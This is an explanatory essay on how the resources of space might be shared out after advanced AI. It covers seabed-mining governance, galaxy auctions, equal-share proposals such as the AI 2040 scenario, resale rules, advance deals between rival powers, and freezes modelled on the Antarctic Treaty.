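Even successful mining might not produce much to share. The $3.7 billion in Wilde's example comes to less than 50 cents per person, spread over the life of the mine. One delegate at the July meeting worried about how to share "little money". Oceans North, an environmental group, cited a study that found existing mines on land could lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed mining, far more than the Authority would earn that year. Cheap metal from asteroids could also hurt the countries that have those mines.

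Members have been negotiating the mining rules since 2014 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). The Authority's head, Leticia Carvalho, wanted them finished by the end of 2026 (Eco-Business, *Deep-sea mining rules stall despite mounting urgency*), but the July meeting ended without an agreement. By then 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause because scientists know so little about the deep sea. Common ownership can't fairly be blamed for all of the delay. Wieffering points out that no company has started commercial deep-sea mining anywhere, even in national waters, where a single government can give permission.

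### When a powerful country licenses its own miners

The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters, under a 1980 American law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries hold exploration contracts with the Authority, applied through its American arm. According to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026), the company wants American permits for many of the same areas. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that applications made outside the convention overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority had reserved, mainly to help developing countries take part.

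Carvalho said that mining without the Authority's permission would violate international law. American officials certified one of The Metals Company's applications anyway, and two conservation groups sued, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December.

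The Authority has struggled to respond. It opened an inquiry into whether the company's subsidiaries had broken their contracts, and the subsidiaries challenged the inquiry before an international tribunal. In July 2026, with the case still open, the Authority's Council extended one subsidiary's contract. Greenpeace complained that the company had used data gathered under its contracts with the Authority to support its American application. The Authority could cancel those contracts, but that would be a weak threat against a company that already had an American permit.

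Member states could refuse to recognise the company's title to the metal, which would make the metal harder to sell. That would do less to deter an AI company that used asteroid metal to build its own computers. Common ownership of space would therefore need the support of every country capable of large-scale industry there, which the Moon Agreement never had.

### Who would run the authority

The Seabed Authority's Council has 36 members. Some seats go to the largest importers of the relevant metals, some to the countries that have invested most in seabed mining, and some to major exporters and to developing countries with special interests. The rest are assigned to balance the Council by region. Italy has agreed to give up its seat to the United States if the United States joins the Authority. The Council can adopt mining rules only by consensus. This protects small countries from a bad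 deal, but it also lets any country that benefits from delay block good rules.

Giving seats to investors makes it more likely that powerful countries will take part, but it also lets those who would pay the rent help set it. This would be far more dangerous in space than on the seabed, because an authority that rationed the Sun's output could decide which countries had enough energy to run their AI. Governments would compete for control of the authority much as they might have competed for the Sun itself.

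Fixed rules would make control of the authority less valuable. If it had to auction every site on a published date and divide the money by a formula, perhaps by paying individuals directly, its officials would have few favours to give. The authority would also need an income that members couldn't withhold. In July 2026, 49 members of the Seabed Authority were at least two years behind with their contributions, and six of them had never paid anything.

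### What a galaxy might sell for

The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa tentatively estimated in 2026 that, if anyone auctioned the reachable galaxies, $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today at an average return might grow into enough to buy an average one by the time of the auction.

His upper figure comes from dividing everything people own, about $500 trillion, by the 20 billion galaxies within reach:

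$500 trillion ÷ 20 billion = $25,000.

If people could bid only with assets that are easy to invest, worth about $260 trillion, the limit would be $13,000. Bidders could afford no more than these amounts, though a galaxy might be worth far more to them. If everyone spent everything they had, they would get galaxies in proportion to their wealth. The result would be the same as if the authority had given the galaxies out on that basis, except that the authority would end up with all the bidders' other property.

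The lower figure comes from a guess about politics. Kwa thinks that if the galaxies sold for less than 1% of the world's assets, or about $250 each, whoever held power a thousand years later would call the auction unfair and might reverse the sales or shoot down the owners' probes.

This danger would not keep the price above $250, because people pay less for something they expect to lose. A buyer who valued secure title to a galaxy at $1,000 but saw a 90% chance of reversal would bid about $100, and such a low price would make reversal even more likely. Kwa partly accepts this, saying that a price below $250 would mean either that almost nobody wanted distant galaxies or that buyers expected to lose them. The authority could set a minimum price, but then it would have to look after the unsold galaxies. Reversal might also come too late, since probes that had left at close to the speed of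 light would have a head start of nearly a thousand light years.

Prices would vary widely around the average. Kwa expects people who want to live traditional lives on Earth to pay almost nothing for any other galaxy, while some buyers would value a remote galaxy nearly as much as a close one. The most distant galaxies would probably be cheapest, because by the time a probe arrived, the expansion of space would have put Earth permanently out of its reach. A royalty or yearly tax from such a galaxy could never get back to Earth, so the authority would have to collect payment before the probe left.

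The estimate also assumes that most people can earn an average return on their savings until the auction. Kwa finds it plausible that they can't, in which case the very rich or AI systems would buy nearly everything. Critics of his estimate doubt that today's investments would keep their share of the world's wealth for so long, because managers might gradually take wealth from passive owners or capital might stop being scarce.

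Even without those problems, bidding would favour people who are already rich over poorer people who want a galaxy much more. At $250 a galaxy, the 26 people with more than $50 billion each could together buy at least 5.2 billion galaxies, about a quarter of the total. Someone with $700, roughly the average for the poorest two-fifths of people, would have to spend more than a third of her wealth to buy one.

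Lending money to poorer bidders can go wrong. In 1996 the FCC reserved some mobile phone licences for smaller companies and let them pay in instalments. One of them, NextWave, bid $4.7 billion and went bankrupt two years later. The legal dispute over its licences lasted until 2003, when the Supreme Court ruled in its favour.

Sharing the auction proceeds equally would help more. There are about 2.5 reachable galaxies for each person alive, so each person would receive the price of about 2.5 galaxies. If they had this money before the bidding, anyone could afford an equal share, whatever the price. People born later would get nothing unless the authority had set something aside for them.

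## Giving every person an equal share

Governments could give people equal shares of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, or about 2.5 each, instead of auctioning the galaxies and sharing the money. The rule is easy to explain, and it gives nobody more for being fast or rich. Most of the disagreement is about what happens afterwards, when some people want to sell their shares, copy themselves or do terrible things with what they own.

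### What a share would contain

Two people with the same number of galaxies could have very unequal holdings. Galaxies fill space fairly evenly on the largest scales, so the number within a given distance rises with the cube of that distance. Only about 4.5 million lie within a billion light years, or one for every 1,800 people. Half of the galaxies that a probe could ever reach are more than 13 billion light years away, near the limit of its range. Someone who hoped to visit her galaxy or exchange messages with it would have little use for one that far away. Galaxies also differ in size, and some have less than a thousandth as many stars as the Milky Way.

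A lottery would at least give everyone the same chances. Opper's *Suppose you are in this hypothetical future situation*, a web page that puts a question to several AI models, describes one in which each person has a one-in-ten-billion chance of winning each star in the Milky Way and each distant galaxy. If ten billion people took part and every draw were independent, they would win two galaxies each on average. But the chance of winning none would be

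(1 − 10⁻¹⁰)^(2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ e⁻² ≈ 0.135,

so about 1.35 billion people would go without. Dealing the galaxies out like cards, two to each person, would prevent this, though distance and size would still depend on luck.

Alternatively, everyone could own a ten-billionth of every galaxy. Each person would get about ten of the Milky Way's 100 billion stars, and as many in every other galaxy of that size. Nobody's share would depend on luck. But one person couldn't look after ten stars in each of billions of galaxies, so people would need companies or trusts to run each galaxy for all its owners, which would bring back the problems of joint ownership.

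A third method is to give everyone the same number of points and let them bid. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended this kind of division in 1981, using the example of shipwrecked people who bid for an island's resources with clamshells. Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 points each, and one nearby galaxy and three remote ones are for sale. Ana would rather have the nearby galaxy than all three remote ones, while Ben wants as much energy as he can get. She spends all her points on the nearby galaxy, he buys the remote ones for 33 points each, and neither would swap with the other. People could bid only with points, so being rich on Earth would give them no advantage. This seems the fairest of the three methods for people who know what they want, but hardly anyone today has an informed preference between galaxies.

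### Who receives a share

A division among everyone alive needs a cutoff date. If governments announced the date in advance, families would have a reason to have children before it, since each baby would add two galaxies to the household's share. A past date would avoid that, but every child born after it would depend on inheriting from her parents.

People can also choose how many galaxies to divide. In *Afterwards*, a short story on the website for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, people first agree to leave alone any galaxy with at least a 1% chance of naturally developing advanced life. This protects a third of the reachable galaxies, and the Earth's 12 billion inhabitants divide the rest equally, so each gets 1.1 galaxies instead of 1.7. That is a small sacrifice for reducing the risk of taking some future civilisation's home, and the agreement would be much harder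 to reach once people had received their shares.

### The plan in AI 2040

The most detailed recent proposal for equal shares is in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which also produced the earlier forecast AI 2027. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. It sees a 5–20% chance of something like it happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo.

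The division of space appears only in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group worried about putting off officials in Washington with descriptions of auctions for galaxies. The authors' comments and their critics' responses give these main elements, some of which are only options:

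- Each person receives claims worth, on average, a ten-billionth of the reachable universe.
- People may trade their claims, including for assets on Earth, perhaps after a waiting period that the authors themselves find somewhat paternalistic.
- Governments might release the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on.
- People who behaved altruistically might receive 10% of the resources.
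- Universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture, apply everywhere.

One argument against letting bargaining power settle the division of space resources is that people would spend the years before superintelligence competing for position instead of cooperating to make it safe. Equal shares would remove much of the incentive to compete, provided people couldn't later use wealth to buy everyone else's share.

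The portion for altruists could bring the competition back in another form. Ten per cent of the reachable galaxies is two billion. If a million people qualified, each would receive 2,000, while an equal division of the other 90% among ten billion people would give everyone 1.8. People would work very hard to look altruistic, and whoever judged them would have enormous power. Spreading the prize among 100 million people would still give each of them 20 galaxies.

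Releasing the resources in stages has clearer benefits. People could correct mistakes between rounds, and those born in the meantime could take part. Even the first 10% would give each of ten billion people a fifth of a galaxy, or about 20 billion stars. One critic suggests going much more slowly, allocating only what lies within 1,000 light years at first and dealing with each further 1,000 light years later. The first round would cover roughly ten million stars, one for every thousand people, and reaching the edge of the affectable universe would take more than 16 million rounds.

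### Whether people may sell

The epilogue accepts that some people will buy up other people's galaxies, so ownership of space will reflect who was rich before superintelligence. According to one critic, it treats this as a tolerable drawback of an otherwise wonderful future, since even the poorest people would be rich by today's standards. The critic objects that politicians might accept a permanent underclass but forget that its members were supposed to be rich.

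The critic compares the plan to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s. From 1992, the government gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies or sell for cash. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the country's industry. The comparison is useful but incomplete. Inflation had destroyed people's savings, so many needed money at once. Vouchers help explain why most Russians ended up with little, but some of the biggest fortunes came from a separate scheme in 1995, in which well-connected banks acquired stakes in oil and metal companies at very low prices.

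People in AI 2040 would be under far less pressure to sell. According to Astral Codex Ten, governments would pay everyone a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. UmamiCuboid, a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, doubts that there would be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell their claims. Even people with only a mild interest in space might refuse, and a few might keep their claims in the hope that new forms of life would worship them.

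But a small minority of sellers would be enough to create very powerful owners. If a tenth of ten billion people sold their shares to the same thousand buyers, each buyer would have a million times as much as an ordinary person. The other nine-tenths of the universe would still belong to people who had kept their equal shares, so the critics could be right to worry even if UmamiCuboid is right about most people. The minority would probably grow too, because a sale is final, while someone who refuses one offer will get others. If one in a thousand of the remaining owners sold each year and never bought back in, 63% of the original owners would have sold after 1,000 years.

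A waiting period before people could sell their claims would give them time to learn what the claims were worth. Buyers could get around it by paying people now for a promise to sell later, so courts would have to refuse to enforce such promises. The waiting period also would not help someone who sold foolishly as soon as it ended.

The critic would instead make the shares inalienable, so that their owners could not transfer them at all. The ban would also cover loans secured against a share and thousand-year leases, which would otherwise work as sales. American law already stops people from signing away their Social Security benefits and most pension rights, and bans on organ sales are common. People also may not sell themselves into slavery, even willingly, and the critic argues that someone who sells the resources she will live on is also selling her own future.

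A total ban on trade would prevent many harmless exchanges. In *Afterwards*, the Psychonauts, who want many blissful experiences and don't mind waiting for them, trade for almost half of the most distant galaxies. Other people prefer to stay on Earth. Without trade, the Psychonauts would keep some nearby galaxies that others valued more, and people with no interest in space would own galaxies they never used. The critic expects nearly everyone to find some use for a share, even if only by mining it and sending the output home, but many galaxies are too far away for anything to be sent back.

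A narrower ban, only on selling one's last star, would address the worry about survival and leave nearly all of space open to trade. If people one day live as software, someone who sold everything might run out of energy and die, but a single star would provide far more energy than one person needs. A star like the Sun could run 2 × 10²⁵ minds that each used as much power as a human brain.

Giving everyone an equal share wouldn't stop a few people from becoming much more powerful than everyone else. Someone who bought a million shares could use the energy for weapons or political influence, and might get the rules changed in their favour. Preventing this would require a limit on how much one person may hold, or a rule that people may exchange space only for other space. Under the second rule, the Psychonauts could still swap near galaxies for far ones, but nobody could buy a galaxy with a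 fortune made on Earth.

| Rule | Could someone lose everything? | Could wealth on Earth buy space? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sale | Yes | Yes | A few people could end up with most of space |
| Sale after a waiting period | Yes, but later | Yes, but later | Only delays the same problem |
| Free sale except for the last star | No | Yes | Large owners could still dominate |
| Swaps of space for space | Only through very bad swaps | Not openly | People could make secret payments |
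| No transfers | No | No | Blocks trades that help both sides |

Allowing swaps while protecting each person's last star looks better than either free sale or a complete ban. This rule would be hard to enforce, because a rich buyer could offer one poor galaxy for a hundred good ones and secretly pay the difference. Some payments would go undetected, but large owners would be easy to notice if a public register listed who held what.

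Letting people sell their shares freely might not even be good for the buyers in the long run. *Dos Capital*, an essay on forecasts that investors will own galaxies, points out that these forecasts assume, without saying so, that people will respect private property forever and on any scale. That assumption seems more plausible when everyone has a similar share to protect. After many sales, most of the people expected to respect the large holdings would have no comparable holdings of their own, and some would be descendants of people who sold for very little.

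### Copies and large families

Giving every person an equal share gives groups a reason to increase their numbers. This matters little if resources are divided once, on a fixed date, because any copies of a person made afterwards would have to live on the original's share. It would be a serious problem for a plan that releases resources in stages. If the second release came a century after the first, a community that doubled every 25 years would be 16 times as large by then and would claim 16 times as many shares.

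Digital minds could multiply much faster. If someone uploaded herself and every copy made another copy each day, she would become 8.6 billion people in 33 days, more than everyone alive now. If each copy counted separately, the copies would get just over half of the next release and just over half of the votes in any majority vote.

One proposed solution is to count all the copies of a person as one person. This works well at first, while the copies are practically identical. After a thousand years of separate lives, they might have different friends, beliefs and projects, and it would be hard to explain why they should share one vote when biological twins each get their own. Someone could also avoid the rule by making minds that were only 90% like her, or by raising ordinary children to obey her. Defenders reply that forcing children to share their parents' aims would violate the universal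 rights. But parents have always tried to pass on their views, and no clear line separates a strict upbringing from forced loyalty.

It might be better to make anyone who creates a new mind provide for it out of their own share. Creating more minds would then bring no extra resources, and nobody would have to decide whether they were really copies. If someone with two galaxies made a billion copies, each could have 200 stars. After 40 doublings there would be about a trillion copies with a fifth of a star each, still far more than a mind needs. But people would be born with very different amounts depending on how many relatives they had, through no choice of their own. Voting would also need a separate rule to stop the copies from outvoting everyone else.

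### What owners might do with their shares

UmamiCuboid also thinks it unwise to give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics. The comment seems to count all Muslims as fundamentalists, which greatly exaggerates how many there are. But even if fundamentalists and fanatics were only 1% of owners, they would have 200 million galaxies between them, and what they did there could matter a great deal to everyone else.

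The plan would let people do what they like within the limits of the universal rights, which AI systems aboard every probe might enforce. Readers have suggested adding a right to leave. This would help someone born into a cruel society, but not a mind whose creator had designed it never to want to leave. UmamiCuboid thinks the bans on slavery and torture are far from sufficient and not very well defined. Even if owners followed all these rules, they might waste their galaxies on something of little value.

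Supporters of the plan point out that people once fought terrible wars over whose faith should prevail, and that agreeing to tolerate one another has worked better than most alternatives. They also expect even the strictest settlers to change their beliefs within a few thousand years at most, a very short time compared with the life of a galaxy. Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, doubts this because AI could be very good at keeping people faithful. Among billions of believers, someone would ask an AI assistant to make sure she never lost her faith, and others might do the same to show that they were just as devout. Past changes in religion are weak evidence about what would happen once believers could do this.

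One suggested remedy would forbid people from making permanent commitments if they don't understand what they are giving up. This rule would be reasonable for an adult who wanted to fix her beliefs forever, but much harder to apply to a child whose parents decided what she could learn about the alternatives.

Even the ban on torture requires a definition of suffering that covers minds very unlike ours. The supplement acknowledges that superintelligent AI might have to think hard about where to draw the boundaries. A commenter objected that AI able to solve this problem could probably solve most other problems in ethics soon afterwards, so the delegates should ask it what an ideal civilisation would look like before signing a treaty to divide space. One author largely agreed, and said the group had described a specific division to make the scenario concrete. The author also conceded that making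 AI so good at philosophy might be very difficult.

### A say in one shared outcome

In an older proposal, from 2004, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would work out, or extrapolate, what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act where those wishes agreed, or cohered. Every person's wishes would count, but they would all be about one future for everyone rather than separate plots of space.

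The two approaches treat minorities differently. Suppose 1% of people want to create miserable minds for entertainment. If everyone gets an equal plot, they have 200 million galaxies to do it in unless a rule stops them. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the other 99% also have a say in what happens there. But the majority would also have a say over Carlsmith's harmless paperclip lovers. An equal division would guarantee the paperclip lovers their own galaxies, while under Yudkowsky's proposal they could make paperclips only if enough other people, on reflection, wanted to leave them room.

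Yudkowsky hoped that counting everyone would give people less reason to fight over the AI's first instructions, much as AI 2040 seeks to discourage jockeying for position. Equal plots probably serve this purpose better because people can check them. Someone can count her stars and compare them with her neighbour's, but if an AI tells her what she would want after a thousand years of reflection, she cannot independently check whether it is right. Even people who like Yudkowsky's idea have struggled to explain it in a paragraph that an ordinary reader would recognise as fair.

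She might also not care what that later version of herself wanted, because a person can change so much in a thousand years that her later wishes seem alien to her now. One suggested revision is to ask what her wiser self would do to help her present self, and to act only where many different simulated versions of her future self agree. This makes strange results less likely, but it depends even more on AI that can model people accurately and that nobody has rigged.

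The two approaches can work together, since people's extrapolated wishes might favour dividing much of space into plots, especially where people disagreed about how to use it. In the story *Afterwards*, people receive their shares first and then spend years debating what is valuable, with help from AI trained in moral philosophy. They never all agree, so they trade and go their separate ways. As fiction, the story doesn't show that such a debate would go well, but it illustrates how equal shares could give everyone a secure position from which to argue.

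The commenter UmamiCuboid would prefer to leave the main decisions to an AI that people had good reason to trust, but admits that this would be harder to achieve politically. UmamiCuboid also doubts that winning people's support would require promising them the whole universe. Dividing 1% of it among ten billion people would give each person a fiftieth of a galaxy, or about two billion stars, and leave the other 99% for people to decide on later.

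## Dividing in advance or postponing the division

Governments could auction, lease or share out space next year or in a thousand years, and the date affects who would agree. Rivals may accept a fair division now because neither knows which of them will lead. Once one pulls ahead, it has less reason to share. The main reason to wait is that an early division would depend on what people know and value today.

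### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

The United States and China could agree to share resources while each still has a chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to take almost everything. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) treats such an agreement as a form of insurance. Each country promises the other a share if it wins, in return for a share if it loses.

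Suppose the prize is one billion units of resources, each side already holds one unit, and the weaker side has a 20% chance of winning everything. It could accept a certain 20% instead. If every tenfold increase matters equally to it, the base-10 logarithm of its total holdings measures how well it does:

Deal: log₁₀(200,000,001) ≈ 8.3

Gamble: 0.2 × log₁₀(1,000,000,001) + 0.8 × log₁₀(1) ≈ 1.8

If value is linear, so that twice as much is always twice as good, the deal and the gamble are equally attractive. The table also shows the stronger side, which would get 80% under the deal and has an 80% chance of winning without a deal.

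| How the side values resources | Side | Deal | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Weaker | 8.3 | 1.8 |
| Logarithmic | Stronger | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| Linear, in millions of units | Weaker | 200 | 200 |
| Linear, in millions of units | Stronger | 800 | 800 |
| Linear, if conflict destroys 10% of the prize | Weaker | 200 | 180 |
| Linear, if conflict destroys 10% of the prize | Stronger | 800 | 720 |

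With logarithmic values, even the stronger side has a lot to gain from dividing the prize in advance. Its score of 7.2 from the gamble equals the score from a guaranteed 16 million units, so it should prefer any guaranteed share above 1.6% of the prize. With linear values, both sides can gain from a deal only if a contest would destroy part of the prize.

These results assume that both sides agree about the odds. If each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, two sides with linear values would both demand 60% and could reach a deal only if they expected conflict to destroy at least a sixth of the prize. Two sides with logarithmic values would still find a deal easily, because a 60% chance of everything is worth only about 250,000 guaranteed units to each.

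It isn't clear which description fits a real government. Officials who mainly want their citizens to be safe and rich would gain little from a second galaxy, so they should be at least as cautious as the logarithm implies. Carlsmith's paperclip lovers, or a movement that wanted as many followers as possible, would value resources closer to linearly. A government that cared only about being stronger than its rival would gain nothing from insurance, since only one of them can be stronger. The case for a deal also weakens if losing isn't so bad. If each side would keep a million units after losing, the weaker side's gamble scores 6.6 instead of 1.8.

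Forethought also calculates how the gain from a deal shrinks as it becomes clearer which side is ahead. In its example, the winner of a contest ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with one, and both value units logarithmically. The gain is whatever remains after each side receives the least it would accept. The last two columns are based on an equal split of this gain.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Gain from a deal | Leader's share | Other side's share |
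|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 30% |
| 95% | 63% | 37% | 82% | 18% |
| 99% | 91% | 9% | 96% | 4% |

Suppose the odds are even today, but in a year one side will have a 90% chance of winning, and nobody knows which. If they wait until then to make a deal, each will get either 70% or 30% of the resources. To a side with logarithmic values, that prospect is worth as much as a guaranteed 46%, only slightly less than the 50% it would get from an even split today. If the odds will be 99 to 1 in a year, waiting is worth about 21%. Never making a deal is far worse, because an even chance of everything or almost nothing is worth 1%. On these figures, the two sides could wait a while without losing much, as long as they made a deal before one of them was nearly certain to win.

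### Holding the winner to its promise

A side confident that it can take everything has a strong reason to break the deal, since sanctions and a bad reputation would no longer hurt it much. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow in step, each watching the other and retaliating against small violations. American and Soviet arms treaties relied on satellites and inspections for this kind of monitoring, and one of them limited missile defences so that both countries would stay vulnerable. Growing in step would fail if one side could grow in secret or win with a single sudden move.

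Each side could also give AI systems the authority to retaliate in proportion to any violation, even if its leaders later wanted to back down. Or the two sides could jointly build an AI-run military force to enforce the treaty against both. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adds that for the treaty to last, each country would have to verify that all the other's military and police AI follows it. People can't yet inspect AI systems well enough to do that. People would also be tempted to seize control of a joint force. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but more hopeful than not.

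*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) summarised the proposal for an online forum. One commenter, OscarD, suggested that the two countries build one superintelligence together and each have influence over its decisions. They would then have no border to fight over, but no independent power would be left to correct any mistake they made in building it. Another commenter, MichaelDickens, replied that countries able to cooperate that closely should agree not to build superintelligence until people broadly agreed that they knew how to make it safe.

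If two countries divide something that others also have a claim to, they hurt those others. Forethought's general argument for voluntary deals, that they help everyone involved and hurt nobody else, therefore doesn't apply. The essay *carving up the future*, about hasty decisions with permanent effects, describes how, within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493, Spain and Portugal agreed on a line dividing the non-Christian world. They had no maps and didn't know that he had found a new continent. The people who lived there had no say, and other European powers later ignored the line. Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. They might prefer two owners of space to one, but a treaty that left them nothing would still treat them unfairly.

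### Trading near galaxies for distant ones

People with different aims can gain by exchanging resources. Philosophers call this moral trade when the aims are moral. Suppose two groups each receive half of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. The first wants places it can visit and stay in touch with, while the second wants energy to support as many happy minds as possible. If the first group takes all 4.5 million galaxies within a billion light years and gives up the rest, its nearby holdings double, and the second group's total rises from 10 billion to almost 20 billion.

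The first group would then hold less than a four-thousandth of all galaxies. The second group's closest galaxies could threaten the first group, which should therefore ask for protection as part of the deal, unless defence turns out to be very easy.

This trade could happen after a division as easily as before, provided the groups still wanted different things. Trades that work as insurance have to be agreed in advance. Forethought gives an example with two people, Annie and Bob, who are equally likely to live in a rich future, where each gets 100 units, or a poorer one, where each gets 10. Which future they get might depend on whether governments ever let private owners buy stars. Annie values resources linearly and Bob logarithmically. He promises her 30 units in the rich future, and she promises him 8 in the poorer one. Her average rises from 55 units to 66, and the guaranteed amount that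 Bob would value as much as his uncertain prospects rises from 31.6 to 35.5. Once they know which future they are in, one of them would only lose from the deal and so would have no reason to agree to it.

People could also trade on unsettled moral questions. Suppose Ava and Ben each own 50 units of resources. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular moral theory is right, and that if it is, each unit would do 100 times as much good. Ben doesn't care about the theory. He agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if it turns out to be right, in return for 6 of hers if it doesn't. This nearly doubles the good Ava expects to do and slightly increases the number of units Ben expects to have. Ava can't gain much more than this, because Ben has only as many units to trade as she already owns. They would also need a judge they both trusted, perhaps an AI, to decide whether the theory was right.

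Courts might not enforce many of these contracts, because in most common-law countries people can't sign away income from an arrangement that doesn't exist yet. Caution is reasonable because someone who sold her share too early could have no way to earn it back once AI did all the work. Forethought suggests that each person could be limited to staking about 10% of what she will eventually receive, and that a court or an AI could cancel deals that were clearly foolish when they were made.

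### The case for waiting

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends delaying large-scale settlement and mining in space. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, a bad first division might be impossible to correct. People are also likely to understand the choice better later.

Toby Ord has proposed a long reflection, in which humanity would try to settle the hardest moral questions before spreading to other stars. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on space governance, estimates a 10–30% chance that people can complete all the hard steps, such as working out what consciousness is. According to the post, superintelligent AI would probably do the work quickly in most successful cases, so a long reflection need not take thousands of years. It is less clear who would decide that the reflection had ended, and whoever held power in the meantime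 could always say that people needed more time.

A delay could apply only to some activities or begin only under certain conditions. Forethought suggests limits that take effect once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. It also suggests that any new space treaty forbid missions beyond the solar system without international agreement, unless inspectors could verify that the missions were scientific. *Space governance*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that governments may compromise more readily on such matters because they care less about gains far in the future. But a government that accepts a rule because it seems irrelevant might well abandon the rule once it has probes ready to launch.

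Early rules could also expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Forethought says the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States. If AI systems come to do most of the world's thinking, rules could expire after a certain amount of computation rather than a number of years.

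### What a delay would cost

Delaying space settlement wastes energy because stars keep burning even when no one uses their light. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that each second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies means the loss of about 10²⁹ potential human lives if people can live as software, or more than 10¹³ if they need biological bodies. Even so, he concluded that people who want as many good lives as possible should care far more about safety than speed. If galaxies stay usable for at least a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes at most 1% of that time, so reducing the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would be worth at least as much.

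A delay also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. Measured in today's distances, the edge of Ord's affectable universe, 16.5 billion light years away, moves one light year closer every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the number of galaxies lost each year is about

3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) × 20 billion ≈ 3.6.

A pause of 1,000 years would lose about 3,600 galaxies, or one in every 5.5 million. For someone who values galaxies linearly, the pause would be worthwhile if it improved the use of the remaining galaxies by more than that fraction.

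People who are alive now might see this differently, because they could die before the pause ends. Bostrom accepts that anyone who cares only about existing people has to balance safety against speed. But a pause in claiming other galaxies needn't delay medical research or most of the growth that would help people today. Leaving the Sun's energy unused would hurt them much more. Forethought estimates that an agreement not to seize space resources could lower the peak of an industrial boom by a factor of about a billion. Governments would therefore find it much easier to postpone claims on distant galaxies than claims on the Sun's energy.

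### The freeze on Antarctic claims

By the 1950s, seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, all seven countries kept their claims, but other countries didn't have to recognise them. Nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one while the treaty is in force. Nothing a country does there during that time can support a claim later, so building more bases gives it no legal advantage.

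The treaty also allowed its members to call for a review after 30 years, partly because, as Forethought notes, they didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. None of them called for one when the 30 years ended in 1991, and that year they agreed to ban mining.

A similar freeze in space would need a rule that work done during the freeze can't support a later claim. The Outer Space Treaty bans claims to territory, but it doesn't settle whether today's activities could support a claim if the ban ended.

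Postponing the division was fairly easy in Antarctica, since nobody could profitably mine beneath the ice. Even there, countries tried to strengthen their positions. In 1978, for example, Argentina arranged for a baby to be born at one of its bases. But running a base for 20 years doesn't give a country the means to build a million more, while running self-copying machines for that long might. A company that controlled most of the asteroids by the end of a freeze on claims might have no legal title to them, but other countries would struggle to make it leave.

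### When one side starts early

A freeze also gives each party a reason to cheat. Suppose two countries would each get 55 if both wait, because better rules make the resources more valuable, and 40 if both race. If only one starts early, it gets 90 and the other gets 5.

| A's result | B waits | B starts early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 55 | 5 |
| A starts early | 90 | 40 |

A and B each do better by starting early, whatever the other does. Both therefore start early and get 40, though both would prefer the 55 they would get if both waited. The freeze can hold if B would quickly notice A starting early and do the same, because A could then expect only about 40 from cheating. Forethought thinks governments are good enough at spying to notice a rival's sudden growth.

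This might be harder to notice in space. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* points out that thin solar collectors would be almost invisible from Earth when turned edge-on, and that a company could claim they only powered its asteroid mine. In the post's rough example, a rival that responded to a $500 million project four years late would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The author is only about 20% sure that anyone could keep such a project secret, and even then not for long. A reader replied that developing the machinery would take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be very hard to hide.

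A single secret launch could break a freeze on probes to other galaxies, because small probes need little energy. Other countries could respond only by launching faster probes of their own, which would start a race.

### How bargaining can start a race

Countries that plan to divide space later have a reason to become stronger before the talks begin. Davies, Francois and Polanco (2024), in *Space Pirates, or, Subsidizing Industrial Sabotage in Outer Space*, use this incentive to explain why governments pay for research that helps their companies disrupt rivals in space, even though international law makes governments liable for the damage. A government whose companies could do more harm can demand better terms in an agreement to ban such attacks.

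Under Lueck and Miceli's formula for shared resources, two equal countries would use up half the value of a prize if they expected to divide it in proportion to what each had spent on preparing. Agreeing at the start to split it equally would avoid that loss.

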